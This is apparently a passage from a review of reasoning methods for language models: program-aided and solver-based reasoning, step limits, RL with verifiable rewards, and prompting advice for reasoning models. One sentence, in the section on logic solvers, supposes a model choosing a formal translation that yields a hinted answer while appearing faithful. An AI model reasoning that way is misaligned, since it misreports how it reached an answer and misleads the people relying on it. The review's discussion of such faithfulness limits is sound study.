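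Some questions need further reasoning after the calculation. In one AQuA problem, the program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer options are times of day. The model then reads the program's result and continues in words. Since 0.05 hours is three minutes, the trains, which start at 11:00 a.m., meet at 1:03 p.m.

### Who carries out the plan

Sprague and colleagues found that a chain of thought usually helps more with carrying out a plan than with making one. In their experiment, the plan was a Python program or a set of logical statements. These are the detailed results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

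| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then chain of thought | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then outside solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

(ContextHub and FOLIO are logic benchmarks. The ContextHub figures are for its easier deductive questions.)

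On GSM8K, having a plan raised the model's score by 3 points over direct answers, and working through the plan added another 52. The model could evidently set up most of these problems but could not get from the plan to the answer in a single step. Gao and colleagues saw the same thing with Codex in 2022. When it wrote a program and then had to give the result without running it, it scored 23.2% on GSM8K, barely more than with direct answers.

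In another test, Gao and colleagues had Codex write each program as a single expression, such as "return 5 + 2 + 2", instead of a series of named steps. Python did all the arithmetic either way, yet accuracy fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. The loss must come from planning, so writing steps helps a model plan as well as calculate. Sprague and colleagues could not have detected this benefit, because their models wrote every plan out in full.

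The outside solver scored clearly higher on GSM-Hard and on ContextHub's deductive questions, but chain-of-thought scored higher on ordinary GSM8K problems for three of the four models in the detailed results. GSM8K problems use small numbers, which the models could already handle in text.

On FOLIO, the solver scored below chain of thought for all four models. FOLIO's questions were written by experts in natural English and are hard to translate into logic, and between 17% and 47% of the translations did not run. The researchers used random guesses for those questions. If a third of the guesses were right, as expected with three options, the solver correctly answered about 77% of the questions for which Llama 3.1 70B's translation ran. Those questions may have been easier than average, but the figure suggests that a system should try chain of thought when a translation fails instead of guessing.

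Sprague and colleagues describe chain-of-thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. The FOLIO results show how much universality matters, since a model using chain-of-thought can always give some answer, even to a question it cannot formalise.

### Giving logic puzzles to a solver

A Python program usually lists the steps of a solution in order. That suits arithmetic better than logic puzzles, where a person may have to assume something, follow the consequences and then go back. In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by having the model only describe the puzzle and leaving existing software to solve it.

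Suppose five books stand on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one. The model represents each book's position as a number from 1 to 5 and writes the clue as "blue_book > yellow_book". After the model translates the other clues, a solver looks for positions that satisfy all of them. A last step turns the solver's output back into words. In a puzzle about the ages of three vehicles, the output "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" might mean that the convertible is the oldest.

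Other puzzles need a different kind of solver, such as a rule engine. One example in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) uses made-up words, so general knowledge is no help. It states that Stella is a dumpus and that no dumpus is red. The model writes the fact as "dumpus(Stella, True)" and the rule as "dumpus($x, True) >> red($x, False)". The rule engine then substitutes Stella for $x and concludes that she is not red.

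Logic-LM used four solvers, each for a different type of problem. Pan and colleagues report an average improvement across five logic benchmarks of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain-of-thought. The advantage was larger on problems that needed more deductive steps.

They also argue that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. Faithful CoT, another method from 2023, divides the work in the same way. The guarantee covers only the steps from the translation to the answer, not why the model chose that translation. A model given a hinted answer could still pick a number that makes its program produce that answer, much as one model did in its trigonometry derivation.

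### Code that Python cannot run

In PAL's object-counting task, the model has to find the number of vegetables in a list that also contains chairs and fridges. It does the hard part, deciding which items are vegetables, as it writes them into a program with their quantities. Python then adds up the quantities.

*Chain of Code* (2023) lets the program call the model for such judgements as it runs. The model could write a loop that checks every item with an "is_vegetable" function. Python has no such function, so the language model supplies the result, "true" for a cauliflower and "false" for a chair, and the program continues. The paper calls this combination of model and interpreter an "LMulator".

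Code is useful even for questions that are only partly formal, such as counting the sarcastic remarks in a review. The interpreter keeps an exact count, but the model still has to judge which remarks are sarcastic, and it can be wrong.

### How programs go wrong

A program that does not run is the easiest failure to notice. Logic-LM sends the solver's error message back to the model, along with examples of common mistakes and their repairs, and lets it retry up to a set limit. *SymbolLKG* (2026) repeats a similar cycle until the code runs or time is up.

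Error messages don't reveal when a program runs but describes the wrong problem. One sentence in Logic-LM's examples says that Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios. If the model writes "at least three", the solver will report no error and may return a valid answer to a different puzzle. *SymbolLKG* describes its output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment, but that is true only of the translated problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of such methods by Yang, Shao and colleagues, names consistent and efficient translation as a key challenge.

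Running the program and comparing its result with a known answer catches many of these errors. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) does this to keep only solutions with correct answers for training a model. A user with a new question has no known answer to compare with, and a wrong program can also produce the right answer by chance.

Some questions, including many about common sense, have no good formal version, and others can be translated into one but have no unique answer. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) handles such cases, and translation errors, by relaxing the strict logic when the solver cannot settle the question.

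Finally, the answer key may be wrong, and GSM-Hard is an example. After changing a number in each problem, Gao and colleagues needed 1,319 new answers. If one of PAL's programs had solved the original problem, they put the new number into that program and used its output as the correct answer. They sampled more programs for problems PAL had at first failed to solve, and worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

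PAL's own programs produced most of the answers it was graded against. A check of 25 of these programs found no mistakes, but a program can be right for the original number and wrong for the new one. If PAL makes the same mistake again in the test, its wrong answer is marked correct.

Some of the altered problems also make no sense. One describes a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. The rest of the problem implies that the rink has −46,593,607 yellow cars. Codex's chain of thought set up the calculation correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, answering −55,828,829. A better model might point out that the problem is impossible, but a scoring program would mark that response wrong.

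These flaws probably explain why accuracy falls on GSM-Hard even with an interpreter. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits, but the solver's score with Llama 3.1 70B was 94.4% on GSM8K and only 68.0% on GSM-Hard. GSM-Hard does show that models make mistakes with large numbers when they calculate in text, but its scores are not a reliable measure of how often a program would solve a sensible problem with large numbers.

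### The Deterministic Horizon

A chain can fail if a problem takes enough steps, even when the numbers are small. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to measure how many steps models can manage before they need a tool. In their main test, the model had to put a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

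Twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, solved between 17% and 42% of puzzles deeper than 20 swaps when reasoning in text, and between 76% and 94% with access to a search program. GPT-4o's accuracy in text fell from 78% at depth 10 to 34% at depth 30, and to below 10% beyond depth 50.

The researchers define the horizon as the depth at which accuracy in text drops below 50%. It was between 19 and 31 for the models in the main comparison.

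If each step had the same chance of being right, accuracy would fall as p to the power n. Guo and colleagues argue that steps also become less reliable as the chain grows, because the model finds it harder to pick out the current state from everything it has written. For GPT-4o, they put the error rate at step d at about 0.02 + 0.001d. The chance that the first m steps are all correct is then at most

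$$\exp\left(-0.02\,m - 0.0005\,m(m+1)\right)$$

The chance of success at 22 steps is 50%, whereas a constant error rate of 2% would make it 64%. On the fitted curve, the chance of success stays at 95% or above for only about two steps. The curve follows GPT-4o's results closely, but the researchers fitted it to those same results, so the match is not an independent test.

The tool did better than text at every depth, even before the horizon where text becomes unreliable. The phrase "becomes necessary" in the paper's subtitle, which refers to tool use, wrongly suggests that text is better up to that point.

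The comparison also favours the tool, because the researchers supplied a search program that always finds the answer. The models only had to use it properly, and they still failed on 6% to 24% of the puzzles through errors in formatting or copying. A model that writes its own program could fail more often, although several models could write a correct one for the Tower of Hanoi.

Guo and colleagues think the horizon reflects a limit in how transformers work, partly because further training hardly changed it. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solved puzzles, its accuracy on the deeper ones rose by 0.9 points. But that result comes from a single small model, and newer models have gone much further on other tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Blocksworld. The range of 19 to 31 therefore seems specific to these models and puzzles rather than a general limit for transformers.

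Tools do still help the strongest models at greater depths, as they did in the 2026 tests of Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8.

### Text or code?

Code is the better choice when a question can be stated clearly in formal terms and the calculation is long, repetitive or full of large numbers. It also helps with tasks that depend on individual letters, which are awkward for a model that reads tokens. When an early version of ChatGPT was asked to count the letters in "intriguing" step by step, it split the word into syllables and got 11. The program it wrote for the same question gave the correct answer, 10.

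Reasoning in text works about as well as code when the arithmetic is easy and the model is strong, as on GSM8K, and it is the only option when a problem has no formal version. Guo and colleagues exclude problems like those in GSM8K from their argument because most take far fewer steps than the horizon.

A model with tools has to make this choice itself, and it can choose badly. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, gave two Qwen3 models a web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. These are their scores in percent, with reasoning mode on. GAIA is a set of tasks that often require looking things up or reading files.

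| Model | Tools | GPQA | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 50.0 | 36.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | All three | 45.5 | 40.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 61.1 | 45.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | All three | 60.1 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

The tools helped a lot on GAIA but lowered the smaller model's score on GPQA. Żywot and colleagues think unnecessary searches led the model to abandon correct answers it could have given without them. If so, the interpreter did not cause the drop. AIME is a better test of code because searching is of little use there. The larger model gained nothing on AIME, and the smaller one gained 3.3 points, which is only two problems if the test had 60, as the scores suggest.

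How the model used its tools mattered more. In another version, the 8B model planned the solution, passed tasks such as running code to other copies of itself, and worked from a short record of the results instead of the full history. It scored 55.0% on AIME, 15 points higher than when it called the tools directly. Turning on the planner's reasoning mode cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1.

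## Models trained to reason, and what the prompts still add

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being shown exemplars or told to, because training has changed its weights to make a long chain the likely response to a hard question. A prompt gives the model a pattern to continue without changing its weights.

### Rewarding right answers

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a chain and a final answer, and a program compares the answer with the correct one without grading the steps. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots relied on people's preferences between replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason verifiable rewards became central to OpenAI's o1,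 DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of chains for the same question. Training then makes each chain more or less likely according to how its reward, $r_i$, compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two chains out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question.

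*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that checking, backtracking and trying alternatives emerge during this training without being programmed in. This makes sense because a chain in which the model corrects a mistake is more likely to end in the right answer and earn the reward. However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites work by Gandhi and colleagues in which models that already showed some of these habits gained from the training, while models without them struggled to improve.

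DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced poorly structured chains of thought that mixed languages. Training the model on worked solutions first fixed these problems, and most developers now use both methods.

The same survey reports that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the models they were trained from. As the serial argument would predict, their improvement therefore comes from longer chains rather than deeper computation on each token.

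### New ability or better odds?

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct chain of reasoning only if the model writes one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their base models, the same models before reinforcement learning. The reasoning models did better with one attempt per question. But when both had many attempts, the base models caught up in coverage, the share of questions with at least one right answer. This suggests that the base models could already produce the right solutions.

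In contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that trained models produced solutions that the base model did not. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports experiments on artificial tasks in which training substantially raised coverage. It argues that training makes a model better at the small sub-tasks it can already do, which lets it complete long solutions it could not complete before.

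For example, suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about six times in a million. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but users can now get solutions to a problem the model almost never solved before.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find out which of a trained model's token choices produce the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

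| What wrote the solution | Right on one attempt (%) | At least one right in 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model recovered about 90% of the gain. Just starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. So the base model could write most of a good solution with steering at the right moments.

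However, when Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own most likely token at the same positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The borrowed tokens also influenced much more than 4% of the text, because the base model continued from each of them. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems at least once and the trained model 61.4%, though the mixture needs more compute per attempt because it runs both models for every token. Training seems to have narrowed the range of solutions the model tries, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. Yet on MATH-500, the trained model solved 84.4% of problems with one attempt, while the base model solved 82.9% at least once in 16 attempts. A base model that would catch up only after hundreds of attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

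Differences in what the models learned before reinforcement learning may partly explain the disagreement. The survey cites experiments on artificial tasks in which models solved unfamiliar problems after reinforcement learning if they had first learned the separate skills, but not if they had first learned from complete solutions.

### What "think step by step" still adds

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the best-known prompt on models trained to reason and models that were not. They put the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to eight models, 25 times for each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step.

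Prompting the five non-reasoning models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to think step by step raised their average accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Responses took 35% to 600% longer, or 5 to 15 seconds longer.

The answers also varied more. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials. This share rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o, but fell for the other three models, by as much as 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small rise in the error rate can cause such a drop. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but at 96% the chance is 36%.

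The three reasoning models gained little or nothing. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20% to 80% longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds.

The experiment measured what the phrase adds to a model that is already reasoning, not whether reasoning helps on GPQA. OpenAI's o-series models have no setting that turns their reasoning off, so o3-mini and o4-mini reasoned before answering whichever prompt they got. Turning on a built-in reasoning mode can matter more than adding the phrase. According to a list of published claims compiled by Ariel and colleagues, it added between 2.1 and 12.7 points in Preet and colleagues' tests, depending on the model.

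Two other results suggest that older prompting methods suit reasoning models badly. DeepSeek reported that including examples in the prompt consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse, and recommended zero-shot prompts. Khan (2025) found that a chain-of-thought prompt with extra constraints helped GPT-4o but did worse than a standard one on GPT-5.

### What developers now advise

Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default and reject requests to switch reasoning off. OpenAI's include GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the models that don't allow reasoning to be switched off. Reasoning can still be switched off in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, except at its two highest effort settings.

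A model may skip reasoning on some requests even when users cannot switch its reasoning off. Claude models assess each request and may answer a simple one without a chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, no effort setting guarantees a chain on every request.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against telling reasoning models to "think step by step" or explain their reasoning, because they already reason internally and the instruction can sometimes make results worse. OpenAI wrote that guide for the o-series. For the later GPT-5.5, it similarly recommends describing the desired outcome and how to judge success, and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

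Anthropic suggests changing the effort setting first and the wording only if that isn't enough. Adding "Please think hard before responding." encourages Claude to reason on that message. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating." is less dependable, and in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Several Claude models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply, and users can see only a summary of it.

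### When longer chains do worse

Accuracy often rises, peaks and then falls as chains get longer, according to several studies in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. Wrong answers also tend to come with longer chains than right ones.

Hard questions produce both longer answers and more errors, so that does not prove that the extra length causes the errors. Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote more on harder questions even with reasoning modes off. On GSM8K and MATH-500, each 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long answer by 11%. A comparison across questions could therefore make length look harmful even if the extra steps were helping.

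Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, dealt with this in two ways. In one test, they told models to use more or less reasoning. In the other, they let each model choose how much to reason, drew five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. Every rank contained the same questions, so differences in difficulty could not explain a fall in accuracy between ranks.

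They built three kinds of task on which longer reasoning might hurt:

- **Counting with distractions.** The prompt says, for example, that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2.
- **Prediction with misleading features.** The model estimates grades from several pieces of information, some of which look relevant but aren't.
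- **Deduction from many clues.** These are logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some possibilities.

On the counting task with irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with longer chains in both tests. In its chains, the model tried to use everything in the prompt. Some chains raised the simple answer, then went back to the distractions.

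DeepSeek-R1's result is harder to interpret. With five distractions, its shortest responses were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%, but its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Perhaps its responses were long because it had already made a mistake. But the amount of reasoning requested only loosely controlled the actual length, so this test may have missed an effect of length on accuracy.

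OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with irrelevant code in the prompt it became more accurate when told to reason more. It had trouble when the distractions made the question resemble a famous paradox, and did better when further distractions hid the resemblance. Gema and colleagues suspect that o3 treated the question as hard because it looked familiar.

On the prediction task, longer reasoning led models to rely on plausible but wrong features. A few exemplars largely corrected this, so exemplars can still help show a reasoning model which information matters. On the logic puzzles, all the models had trouble staying focused as their reasoning got longer.

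Accuracy did not fall with longer reasoning on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic benchmarks. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures, so their results show that extra reasoning can hurt accuracy, not that it usually does.

The more common problem is wasted tokens. On trivial questions, reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models for little gain, often because they don't stop once they have the answer. On harder questions, they may start many approaches without following a promising one far enough. Telling a model to think for longer won't necessarily fix that, because it could use the extra tokens to start another approach.

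Models that reason at greater length do not reliably correct their own reasoning either. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When asked to judge reasoning about a different question, such as one on photosynthesis instead of a polynomial, the models usually recognised that it was irrelevant. But when the researchers put the same text at the start of a model's own chain, the model tended to continue from it, and accuracy fell sharply.

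Short irrelevant openings misled larger models more easily than smaller ones. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped a lot when the planted reasoning was wrong, but the models still did much worse than when they started from scratch.

Training can change how the length of reasoning affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model much worse and brought no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. With added rewards for good reasoning and penalties for excess, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

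### Effort settings and length limits

An effort setting roughly controls how much a model reasons. It doesn't fix the number of tokens, and the model still writes less on simple tasks. OpenAI recommends its "xhigh" setting only where a user's own tests show a clear benefit. That is sensible advice for any setting above the default, because accuracy can peak and then fall as reasoning increases.

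A token limit strictly caps the hidden reasoning and the reply combined, but it does not make the model plan a shorter solution. The model can use the whole limit on reasoning and return no visible answer, and the user still pays. OpenAI suggests setting aside at least 25,000 tokens when first trying its reasoning models.

Cutting a chain of thought short works better if the model then has to answer, as Qwen3-8B had to on the questions about beliefs. An ordinary token limit can end the response before the model has answered.

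When a response reaches the limit, Anthropic recommends raising the limit if the question needed the reasoning and lowering the effort if it didn't. In a task with several tool calls, the limit applies to each request separately, so it does not cap the cost of the whole task.

### Sampling, wrappers and tools

Reasoning models still benefit from more than one attempt if something can pick out a correct answer. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained solved about twice as many AIME problems with 16 attempts as with one, and about three times as many with 256. It averaged 6,504 tokens per response, so 16 attempts use about 104,000 tokens per problem and 256 use about 1.7 million. These gains require a perfect checker, and choosing the answer by vote would do worse.

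OpenAI offers a "pro" mode on some models that uses more computation for each answer, and it charges for all the tokens at the model's standard rate. A compute-matched test of a custom wrapper could use this mode, or a higher effort setting, as its baseline.

Tree search adds less to a model that already backtracks within its own chain of thought, as some reasoning models do on the Game of 24. A tree or graph can still help if a program checks partial results exactly, because reasoning models are poor at recovering from a bad start. But if a weak evaluator accepts a flawed partial solution, the model may continue from it.

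How much outside structure helps may also depend on how capable the model is. In a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues, listed by Ariel and colleagues, models of middling ability gained the most from updated agent harnesses, the software that runs a model through a task and connects it to tools.

Tools can supply what a longer chain of thought cannot, such as a document the model has never seen or the exact calculation that Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 needed on very deep problems. Current Claude models can also reason between tool calls, so they can check each result before choosing the next step.
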